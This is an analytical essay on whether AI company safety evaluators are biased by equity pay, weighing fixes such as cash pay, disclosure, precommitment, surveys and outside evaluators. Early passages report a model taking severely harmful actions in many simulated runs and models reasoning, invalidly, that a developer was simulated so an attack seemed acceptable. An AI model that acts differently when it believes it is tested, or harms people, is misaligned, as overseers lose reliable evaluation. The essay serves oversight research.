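Readers can check a company's statements about a public incident more easily than they can check what it leaves out or plays down. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release. But it also reports an unflattering result from Anthropic's own assessment, in which the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the safety document Anthropic published with those models disclosed the areas where safety had got worse, but quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Employees who report every number honestly can therefore still mislead people who read only the summary.

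AISI's method of looking for bias in the model could also help find bias in safety reports written by people. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the developer was real. Mythos 5 often took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was simulated, although many human programmers use such files. All the invalid arguments supported the view that the developer was simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable. Ordinary carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions, so if nearly all the mistakes in a company's past safety reports made its models look safer, that would be evidence of bias, even if the evaluators believed they were unbiased.

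### Claims that cost the speaker something

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker if others believed it. American courts generally exclude second-hand testimony, but they can make an exception for a remark that would have damaged the speaker's finances or exposed them to prosecution, because people rarely invent such things about themselves.

A statement is against the speaker's interest only if the speaker stands to lose something when people believe it. Coxon lost equity by leaving Anthropic early, but he would have lost it even if he had said nothing. After he left, he had no Anthropic shares that his criticism could devalue. He did have shares in OpenAI, so his claim that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly was against his interest, while the same claim about Anthropic was not. The equity he gave up is still good evidence that he meant what he said about both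 companies.

A researcher who forfeits $1 million over a belief about a model's safety shows only that the belief is sincere. The sacrifice rules out lying for money, but the researcher could still be wrong, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

An employee's warning can also hurt the company less than it seems to. An oil company suffers when an employee says its product is dangerous, but when an employee of an AI company says that AI could take over the world, some investors may take it as a sign that the technology is extremely powerful. A narrower admission, such as that a test was too short or that a safeguard failed, doesn't make the technology sound powerful.

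### How far should one opinion move an outsider?

A simple calculation shows roughly how much weight a biased opinion deserves. The numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often AI employees call poor precautions adequate. Suppose an outsider thinks a company's precautions are as likely to be adequate as inadequate. Imagine 200 such companies, 100 with adequate precautions and 100 without, and one insider at each.

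If the insiders are neutral, they say "adequate" at 90 of the 100 adequate companies and 30 of the 100 inadequate ones. The outsider hears "adequate" 120 times, and it is true 90 times, or 75%. If the insiders are biased towards their employer, they say "adequate" at 98 of the adequate companies and 80 of the inadequate ones. They are right 98 times out of 178, or 55%, so hearing "adequate" from one of them raises the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 55%.

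The biased insiders would say "inadequate" only 22 times, at 20 inadequate companies and two adequate ones. After hearing "inadequate" from one of them, the outsider should put the chance that the precautions are adequate at 9%. The last row of the table covers critics who are equally biased in the other direction.

| Speaker | Chance that precautions are adequate, after "adequate" | After "inadequate" |
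|---|---|---|
| Neutral insider | 75% | 12.5% |
| Insider biased towards the employer | 55% | 9% |
| Critic biased against the company | 91% | 45% |

Criticism from the biased insider is slightly stronger evidence than criticism from the neutral one, because the biased insider had to overcome the bias to give it. Praise from a hostile critic is strong evidence for the same reason. A biased speaker's usual opinion is weak evidence, but several such opinions can add up. If five biased insiders reached their opinions separately and all said "adequate", the chance that safety is adequate would rise to 73%, almost as high as after hearing one neutral insider.

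These figures apply to an insider whom the outsider chose and asked, but most of the people in the public record came forward on their own. In a company with 1,000 employees, all biased towards it as in the example, about 20 will think its precautions are inadequate if they are in fact adequate, and about 200 will if they are not. An outsider who reads three critical posts and applies the 9% figure to each would become almost certain that the company was unsafe, even though a company with adequate precautions would also have more than enough critics to write them.

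The same problem affects Coxon and the colleagues who backed him, at a company of more than 5,000 people. Four critics can't establish what share of the staff agree with them. But specific claims that others can confirm, such as Leike's complaint about computing power or Coxon's remark about models recognising tests, could count for more than a general verdict. Coxon's remark no longer depended on his word after Järviniemi and colleagues found that several models often suspected they were being tested.

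### Accurate forecasts of AI progress

Predictions about AI's abilities are easier to check than opinions about its safety. Forecasters outside the companies have often underestimated those abilities. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting other events, gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

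Dario Amodei erred in the other direction when he predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, as Axios reported.

Amodei had a fortune that depended on fast progress, and his prediction was wrong about the timing. But anyone who had dismissed it as sales talk would have been unprepared for how much code Claude was writing by mid-2026. That weakens the suspicion that warnings about very powerful AI are only marketing, at least for their claims about how powerful AI will be.

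Company leaders foresaw rapid progress, but that is not a good reason to trust them on safety. When progress is very fast, a person who always predicts fast progress will usually be right, whether they have studied the evidence or just want it to be true. Leaders had an interest in believing that progress would be rapid, and they happened to be right. They also have an interest in believing that their precautions are adequate, but nobody has yet been able to check whether they are.

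Leaders are also better placed to predict capabilities than to judge safety. They see unreleased models months before the public does, and they decide how much to spend on the next one. They have no such private knowledge of how a model would behave if it had far more power than any model has had. The same people's accuracy can vary greatly by subject. Google's traders were nearly unbiased about how many people would use a product, but far too optimistic about when colleagues would finish it.

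Rapid progress is a reason to worry more about safety. The faster models improve, the less time evaluators have to understand each one before the next arrives, and last year's precautions may not be adequate for this year's models.

### What critics stand to gain

Warnings can bring attention, which can lead to job offers, donations and invitations to speak. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him. Lichtenberg puts the views at 6.1 million for Leike's post and about 1 million for Sharma's. A critic with a large audience may find it hard to say later that they overestimated the danger.

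The size of a warning's audience doesn't show how good the warning is. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon was repeating what more senior people had said since 2023, and reached more people because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, whether true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

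Some critics join competitors or start new companies. Landymore remarks that resignations over safety are often advertisements for the person leaving, or for a startup that promises to be safer than ever. A critic who moves from one AI company to another, as Leike did, normally receives equity in the new one and may gain if customers and researchers lose confidence in the old one. Coxon attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same post and wanted both to slow down, which would probably have made his OpenAI shares less valuable, although in principle they could have gained from damage to Anthropic. A critic who held shares in one company and attacked only its rival would deserve more suspicion.

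Critics are also susceptible to motivated reasoning. Someone who has given up $1 million and a promising career would find it painful to conclude that the company had been careful.

Complaints not meant for the public are harder to dismiss as attention-seeking. Landymore reports that before Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI, he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm. The message was about research on AI's economic effects, and Cunningham may have had grievances of his own. But an internal message reaches the public only if someone leaks it, and the colleagues who read it know enough to object if it is wrong.

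### Rejecting an argument because of who makes it

Someone's stake in a company is a reason to doubt their word, but rejecting their argument because of that stake is an ad hominem fallacy if the argument can be checked without trusting them. Coxon argued that companies under pressure to race will skip steps in overseeing their models. A researcher could test this by comparing how long companies spend testing models when a rival is about to release one and when none is. The number of OpenAI shares Coxon owns would not affect the result.

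The same is true of arguments that favour a company. Anthropic's point about the faulty instructions was convenient for Anthropic, but a reader can confirm it from AISI's own account. Anthropic also described the method and limits of its replay experiments, and AISI ran similar ones. But when Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, or an evaluator says that an unreleased model seemed safe, outsiders mostly have to rely on that person's judgement, so what that person stands to gain or lose matters much more.

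Most statements combine checkable facts with the speaker's judgement. When an evaluator writes that a model poses little risk because it failed every test of its ability to help make a weapon, outsiders may be able to check the test results, but they are relying on the evaluator's judgement that the tests were hard enough. An outsider who knows that the evaluator owns $10 million of the developer's shares should examine the choice of tests closely but should not dismiss the results.

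People can also be too suspicious to learn from insiders. Some treat an AI company's warnings as marketing and its reassurances as self-interest. Others assume that every critic who leaves is bitter and that every critic who stays can't be very worried. Either way, they have a reason to dismiss whatever an insider says, even when it is true.

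## Should people who judge safety be paid in shares?

Outsiders trust a safety report less when the people who wrote it own shares in the company, and the company could respond by paying those people some other way. Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, proposed that AI companies pay safety evaluators in cash. The argument runs like this:

1. AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release.
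2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
3. Evaluators who find a serious danger may have to recommend stopping.
4. The people whose job is to sound the alarm could therefore lose huge sums by doing it, and they gain if they find the model safe.

If the company paid them the same amount in cash, they would earn as much after recommending a delay as after recommending a release.

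How far the shares would fall is uncertain. A delay of two weeks might hardly affect the price, while an end to new models could wipe out most of the value of a company that sells little else. Scholl's argument is therefore strongest for the biggest decisions, where a mistake would also do the most harm.

### Warnings that cost the speaker money

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, favours cash pay, but in the discussion of Scholl's post he reported the strongest objection he knew, without endorsing it. The objection is that colleagues have a reason to believe an evaluator who owns as many shares as they do, because that evaluator loses money by calling for a delay. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone paid as they are than to someone on special terms, whom they might associate with the company's outside critics.

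Scholl thought this was backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then act on the estimate, preferably under rules it set beforehand. If the decision depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much they lost by giving the warning, the company's risk management is broken. Greenblatt agreed but didn't expect companies to fix this soon. He thought a key question was how often evaluators fail to give a warning and how often the company ignores one.

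Owning shares makes a person's warning somewhat more credible, but it also makes them less likely to give one. In the earlier example of 100 companies with poor precautions, neutral insiders would criticise 70, while insiders biased towards their employer would criticise only 20. Criticism from the biased group is slightly stronger evidence, but 50 warnings are missing. Greenblatt thought the case for equity would be good if every evaluator were incorruptible, because they would all speak up and lose money by doing so. Companies have no way of hiring only such people.

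The best choice may also depend on whom the evaluator needs to convince. In a later discussion, one participant thought that an evaluator could persuade colleagues by pointing out that a delay would lower the value of everyone's shares, including the evaluator's. Outsiders often can't tell what helps the company, and many think that talk of extinction is good for business, so they would find someone with no shares easier to trust. Coxon, who left before his Anthropic equity vested, gave this reason to trust him when he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

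### Bias that cash would leave in place

An evaluator paid in cash still depends on the company for their salary, promotions and most of their friends, so they could misjudge it even without owning shares, as Andersen's auditors misjudged Enron.

People outside the company have similar ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has rules on evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules don't cover pending job offers and can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether the company will invite them back. In his invented example, an evaluator has given his shares to his sister, who offers him a job at four times his salary while he is evaluating her company.

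These ties are a reason to expect less from cash pay, but shares can still do harm. A company could make matters worse by advertising cash pay as proof that its evaluators are independent when they still depend just as much on their managers.

Paying evaluators in cash would also not change the incentives of the people who read their reports. At most companies, executives with far larger shareholdings decide whether to release a model. One participant in the discussion of Scholl's post wanted no technical or policy staff to have a share in the profits, so that fewer people had a reason to overlook danger. Extending the rule to all of these staff would remove more of the conflict of interest, but it would cost much more.

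### What it would cost

In the same discussion, a participant estimated that the largest AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. For each person paid $900,000, a company would have to replace $600,000 of equity a year, which comes to $600 million for 1,000 employees but only $30 million for 50 evaluators.

| | 1,000 employees | 50 evaluators |
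|---|---|---|
| Extra cash each year | $600m | $30m |
| Compared with OpenAI's reported annual loss in 2024, $5bn | 12% | 0.6% |
| Compared with Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, $67bn a year | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Compared with Anthropic's cash before its listing, $131bn | 0.5% | 0.02% |

The revenue and cash figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company without spare cash could sell investors the shares it would have granted to evaluators, and pay the evaluators with the proceeds. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to NPR (2026), so even $600 million is less than a thousandth of that valuation. The cost may be somewhat higher than these figures, because employees who overvalue their shares will want more than $600,000 in cash to give up $600,000 of equity.

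Higher valuations have made it easier for AI developers to afford to pay safety evaluators in cash, but have also made it harder for evaluators to accept cash instead of shares. Suppose an evaluator joined Anthropic in February 2026, when it was worth $350 billion, and received $2.4 million in equity vesting over four years. By the listing, that grant could have been worth up to about $10 million, while a colleague who took cash would still have been due $2.4 million. The company might have to pay evaluators a premium for missing such gains, or lose some of them to teams that build models.

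Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes paying safety staff the same amount in cash, which Scholl's post seems to suggest, from paying them less. Lower pay would push strong researchers who care about both safety and money towards making models more capable. The people most likely to refuse equal pay in cash are those who expect the company's shares to rise sharply, and a company may not want its evaluators to be the employees with the most faith in its success.

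A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, though it should know who judges its models' safety however it pays them. An engineer who moved into the role would have to give up future equity, and one who moved out would start receiving it again, so people might move between roles less often.

### Why one employee accepted shares

Carlsmith led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity.

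Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. Shares could bias an employee's view of the risks, or an employee could see the risks accurately and still prefer what was good for shareholders. He recognised that refusing the equity would do much to solve both problems, but he thought it was too much money to turn down casually. He could donate some of it. It could also give him security and freedom in his career, pay for his own projects, and help his family or any children he might have. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

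Carlsmith planned to accept the equity for now, discuss the question with colleagues and friends, and give the shares up if he later decided he should. He also intended to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares collapse. Low spending would make it easier to resign, but he would still hope the shares did well. The plan also relies on him to judge the conflict of interest after it has had time to affect him. A rule fixed in advance, such as selling everything above a certain sum, would avoid that problem.

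Carlsmith's position does not appear to have changed. He was still at Anthropic in March 2026, when he described his work in a talk at Yale Law School, and he did not mention equity (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). The money at stake has grown since he made the decision. Hill estimates that a typical employee hired in 2025 holds equity worth $50 million to $70 million at the listing price, although someone who joined in November may well have less.

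### Shares pledged to charity

Some employees have promised to give much of their equity away. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion of their roughly $20 billion in shares at the listing price.

Pledging shares to charity reduces what the owner can gain personally, but the charity still receives more if the share price is high. Anthropic has strengthened this effect by matching its employees' donations. An employee who commented on Carlsmith's post said that relatively early staff could have donations of up to half their equity matched three to one, and later staff up to a quarter matched one to one. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's figures for investors gave some indication of how much money would go to non-profits and what this would cost shareholders.

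The table shows what a 5% fall in the share price would cost an employee with $20 million of equity, assuming the company's contribution is also in shares.

| Pledge | Employee keeps | Charities receive | Employee loses | Charities lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $0 | $1m | $0 |
| A quarter, matched one to one | $15m | $10m | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| Half, matched three to one | $10m | $40m | $500,000 | $2m |
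| 80%, unmatched | $4m | $16m | $200,000 | $800,000 |

An early employee who cares as much about the charities as about their own wealth would have 2.5 times as much to lose after pledging half their shares. They may also find this motive harder to distrust than greed, because approving a doubtful model to protect money for malaria nets can feel like doing good, while doing it to protect their own fortune may make them feel guilty. The donor still has a stake in the share price until the charity has received the shares and sold them.

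The Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to donate half his equity, replied to this worry that giving it up would hardly change his incentives. His colleagues would donate far more to the same kinds of causes, he said, so he already had "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" to want Anthropic to succeed. The size of the co-founders' pledges supports his claim. Their pledged shares were worth about $130 billion at the close of the first day's trading, 26,000 times a $5 million pledge.

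If he is right, paying evaluators in cash would not remove the charitable part of the conflict for those who share the donors' aims. This is a reason to have some evaluators whose favourite causes don't depend on the company's donors, but only a weak reason to give evaluators shares, because the personal part of the conflict would remain. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* suggests that the donors' shared interest in Anthropic could also affect which causes get money, without anyone planning it. However, employees of drug companies sometimes donate to the industry's critics, and Anthropic's staff may do the same.

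The employee also said that he had never noticed his equity influencing him when he argued for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions, and the agents in the company-valuation experiment greatly underestimated their own bias. The employee's better argument was that friends and surroundings probably bias him much more than shares do, but a company can change how it pays people more easily than it can change their friends.

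### Selling early

Evaluators who already own shares could sell them and buy a broad fund. If the employer made up 3% of the fund, a 5% fall in its share price would cost someone with $10 million invested about $15,000, compared with $500,000 if they had kept the shares. The fund would probably hold other AI companies too, and Carlsmith already owned some shares in such companies. Scholl would prefer people who assess risk to avoid these as well, but admits this is difficult. One evaluator also has much less influence over the whole industry than over their own employer.

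At Anthropic, the lock-up prevents evaluators from selling most of their shares until at least 2027. The company and its banks could have exempted them, because 50 evaluators with average holdings of $44 million would own only about $2.2 billion of a $1.5 trillion company. Anthropic could also buy the shares itself, and would receive stock worth the $2.2 billion it spent.

Evaluators often know test results that the public doesn't, so they could break insider trading law by choosing when to sell their shares. They can avoid this by scheduling sales in advance, as American rules allow. If the company required every evaluator to sell on a fixed timetable, investors would also have no reason to treat a sale as a sign of trouble. Capital gains tax is another obstacle to selling. American law lets federal officials postpone it when they have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest, but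 doesn't let employees of private companies do the same.

Selling shares later is less useful than never receiving them, because an evaluator's opinions may persist after the sale, as some advisers' opinions did after their bonus ended.

### Shares that pay only if AI turns out well

Some people worry that an evaluator paid only in cash would have no stake in the future. Ordinary shares are a poor way to provide one, because their price can rise for years while a danger builds up. One participant in the discussion of Scholl's post suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely brought enormous benefits.

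Suppose releasing a model would raise the share price by 5% but add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that made all the company's shares worthless. An evaluator with $10 million in ordinary shares would gain about $400,000 on average from the release. If the evaluator were instead promised $10 million only if AI turned out well, the release would cost them about $100,000 on average.

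But somebody would have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether AI had turned out well, and the evaluators would want the answer to be yes. If the terms required the company itself to produce the benefits, evaluators would still want it to beat its rivals. And an evaluator who had persuaded themselves that the release added no danger would see no reason to delay it.

Another participant suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. A third replied that this would exclude anyone without other income, and that an evaluator short of money is easier to influence. A correct warning might also never be proved right if the company acted on it and no disaster followed.

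Until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed American national bank could be required to pay up to the face value of their shares, on top of losing their investment. A similar rule for AI companies would give executives and investors a reason to want accurate warnings, although no payment could make up for the worst disasters.

### What companies do now

No leading AI company is known to pay its own safety evaluators only in cash. In 2024, a commenter on Scholl's post noted that job advertisements at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI seemed to confirm that safety staff received equity. None of the three appears to have announced a different policy since.

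Anthropic does apply the principle to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested" and can generally elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and both groups own many shares.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) stated that outside evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". Anthropic's own evaluators do similar work and have the same conflict of interest if they own its shares. Employees would know the models just as well if they were paid in cash, so the same rule could apply to them even if Anthropic hires them for that knowledge and hires outsiders for their independence.

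Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to paying evaluators in cash. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation by outsiders who work inside AI companies. That averages at least $200 million a year, nearly seven times the estimated cost of paying 50 of its own evaluators in cash. Accenture's evaluators will depend on Anthropic for money even if they own none of its shares. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

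## Which other safeguards reduce the problem?

Paying evaluators in cash would leave their other ties to the company in place. Companies and governments can also limit the bias in other ways, for example by printing the evaluator's shareholding on the report or making it illegal to dismiss a whistleblower. Most of these safeguards help people say what they already think. Fewer change their views, and hardly any deal with who joined the company and who left.

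### Disclosing the conflict

An AI company could state in each safety report how many company shares the report's authors own, so that readers could discount the report accordingly. This would be easy to do, but in an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the fullest account, covering this experiment and a later one.

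In the first, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely. Some earned more if their estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more from high guesses suggested $20.16 when estimators didn't know about this conflict of interest, and $24.16 when a note in large type disclosed it.

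The second experiment, published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), had 261 participants and used four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers knew what similar houses nearby had sold for, and those who had to disclose a conflict of interest wrote the disclosure by hand.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
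|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $2,000 | $31,000 | $52,000 |
| Amount the estimator took off | $700 | $11,000 | $26,000 |
| Estimator's final figure | $203,000 | $221,000 | $230,000 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Estimators who learned of their advisers' conflict of interest subtracted about $14,000 more from the advice they received, but the advisers had raised that advice by $19,000. The rise in the estimators' final figures could have been due to chance, but the fall in their earnings was less likely to be, because their guesses were also more scattered.

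Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why disclosure made advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In a follow-up study, people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first, which supported the second explanation. A direct repeat of the house experiment again found that disclosure increased bias.

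Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on people to follow the advice they receive. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which some advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but refusing it would have seemed like an accusation. The pressure eased when they heard about the conflict privately from someone else, or could choose out of the adviser's sight. It might therefore affect an executive who meets the evaluators every week, but not a stranger reading their report.

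Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, with professional financial and medical advisers, who are supposed to put clients first, typically giving less biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that several of the favourable experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying. In one, advisers knew the right answer to within a narrow range, so a suggestion outside that range was clearly a lie. Disclosure does less to reduce bias in advisers who sincerely believe their advice. In the house experiment, advisers' private estimates were almost the same in every group, so they too mostly knew they were exaggerating. Neither set of results is much evidence about evaluators who have persuaded themselves that a model is safe.

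The most useful finding for AI companies is that disclosure can discourage people from accepting a conflict of interest they are free to refuse. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped someone estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict, disclosing it increased their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. When they could choose between conflicted and unconflicted pay, 63% took the conflicted pay if it would stay secret, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. With that choice, the people they advised were right 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without. Disclosure might therefore help more at a company that let evaluators choose cash instead of shares, and published each person's choice, than at one that gave everyone shares and disclosed that it had.

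Readers may also ignore disclosures. In a trial described by Maderer (2019) for Carnegie Mellon University, telling a journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts did not change their recommendations. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people properly discounted conflicted advice only when it was obviously biased and arrived at the same time as unconflicted advice, with both clearly labelled. An outside evaluator's report would therefore be most useful if published next to the company's own. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues that policy should aim to resolve conflicts instead of just revealing them.

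### Deciding in advance

Evaluators can write down, before they see any results, what would make them object, go to the board or resign. One might write, "If the model gives real help in more than two of the ten weapons tests and we release it without new safeguards, I will write to the board." This is one of the few precautions that protect what evaluators believe about safety. Thiokol's engineers compared each damaged seal with the damage they had already accepted, and a dated note would have reminded them of their original standard.

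Nobody appears to have tested such notes on AI employees, but people in other fields have made less biased judgements after committing to a standard. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked volunteers to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. Volunteers tended to decide that whatever qualifications the man had were the important ones. Those who had to rank the qualifications before meeting the candidates showed no such bias.

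Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a clear benefit. Around 2000, researchers began to register in advance which result they would judge a treatment by, and only two of the next 25 trials found a benefit. Existing treatments may have become harder to improve on, but researchers could also no longer pick whichever result looked best.

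A private note is easy to reinterpret, so an evaluator would do better to give a copy, without anything confidential, to someone who will ask about it. The note also can't cover a danger nobody foresaw. "I would resign" is often the wrong promise, because resigning removes the one person who had noticed the problem.

Employees who keep their spending low, as Carlsmith planned to do, have less reason to fear losing their job. Savings of $1 million last 40 months for someone who spends $25,000 a month, and more than ten years for someone who spends $8,000. That should make it easier to risk annoying a manager, although no study has checked whether AI employees who spend less speak up more. Savings don't extend the 60-day limit for someone on an H-1B visa. They may also worsen the selection effect, because employees who have doubts and can afford to leave often will.

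### Asking the staff

An anonymous survey can reveal doubts that employees won't voice openly, but the surveys at Moody's and Boeing did not end the pressure on staff. A survey is harder to ignore if the board sees the results at the same time as management, or if the company has promised to publish them.

Evaluation teams are small, and people in a team of eight may doubt that their answers are really anonymous. A method called randomised response gives them deniability. Each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" on heads whatever they think, and answers truthfully on tails. If the question is whether the company's precautions are inadequate, nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was sincere. But the company can still estimate the true share, because about half of all answers are automatic:

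true share = (share saying yes − 0.5) / 0.5

If 60% say yes, about 20% actually think the precautions are inadequate. The method makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 employees it would usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true figure, but with 50 evaluators it could easily be off by 25 points. The method therefore works better for surveying a whole company than its safety team.

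Staff surveys miss people who have already left. One of the few remedies for this selection effect is for an outside organisation to interview everyone who leaves a safety team and publish a summary once there are enough interviews to hide who said what.

Internal forecasting can also correct beliefs by giving people feedback. Google's prediction markets became less optimistic partly because inaccurate traders stopped trading. A safety team could get feedback without a market by having evaluators record the odds on questions that will soon be settled, such as whether outsiders will bypass a model's safeguards within 30 days. Suppose an evaluator gives a 5% chance to each of 40 such events, and eight happen instead of the expected two. If the estimates were right and the events independent, the chance of eight or more happening would be less than one in a thousand. The company would then have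 good reason to add a safety margin to that person's judgements, whether the cause was shares, friendship or temperament.

A manager who picks only easy forecasting questions will make the team look well calibrated, so somebody outside the team should choose some of the questions.

### Formal dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its staff a procedure for challenging its decisions. An employee who disagrees with an established position on a safety question can submit a "differing professional opinion". Managers then appoint a panel of people who did not work on the decision, and the employee can nominate one of them. A senior official issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

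Michael Peck used the procedure in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, and argued that it should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC reviewed his case, rejected it in 2014 and let the plant keep running. Peck may have been wrong, so the rejection doesn't show that the procedure failed. The procedure made the NRC answer his argument in writing, which an informal complaint would not have done.

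A formal route for raising concerns weakens the unspoken rule against going over the boss's head, because the organisation has said that staff may do so. But it doesn't remove the fear of speaking up. In the NRC's own studies, some employees who had used its formal routes said this had hurt their careers.

A written record of formal objections may be as useful as the decisions made on each one. If an AI company recorded every objection, what it decided and what happened next, it could work out how often its dissenters were right, which investigators can seldom do after a disaster.

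California already requires large developers to let certain safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, under a 2025 law known as SB 53 (its employment provisions are on FindLaw). The company must tell the employee each month what it has done about the report, and must share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also have "reasonable cause", so someone who reports an honest suspicion with little evidence could be identified and fired.

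### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

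The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots distrusted it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report about a mistake or hazard.
2. NASA's analysts may call the person with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and send back a dated slip as proof of the report.
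3. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule, the slip spares them a fine or suspension, provided that they reported within ten days, had not acted deliberately, and had no other recent violation.
4. NASA warns airlines and the FAA about hazards and publishes the anonymous reports in a database.

The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. Since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard doesn't measure how common it is. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft and training account for much of that, so nobody can say how many lives the system has saved.

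Immunity gives people a reason to report their own errors, which nobody else may have seen. At an AI developer, it would help an evaluator who realised after a model's release that they had set up a test badly. An outside host keeps the report away from anyone who could punish the person who wrote it. Employees of AI developers mostly fear their employer rather than a regulator, so they would need the company to promise in advance not to dismiss or sue anyone for reporting to the host.

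Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps five people ran a particular test on a particular model. The organization running the reporting system could pool reports from several companies and wait a few months before publishing them. Evaluators could still learn from one another's mistakes, but the reports would come out too late to stop a release.

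### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators address all three effects. They don't own the company's shares, they can publish what its employees won't say, and the company didn't hire them for sharing its outlook. Government institutes such as AISI and non-profits such as METR come closest to fitting this description. AISI's account of the Mythos 5 incident was less favourable to Anthropic's newer models than Anthropic's own. But outsiders depend on the company for access, know its systems less well than employees do, and may hope to work there.

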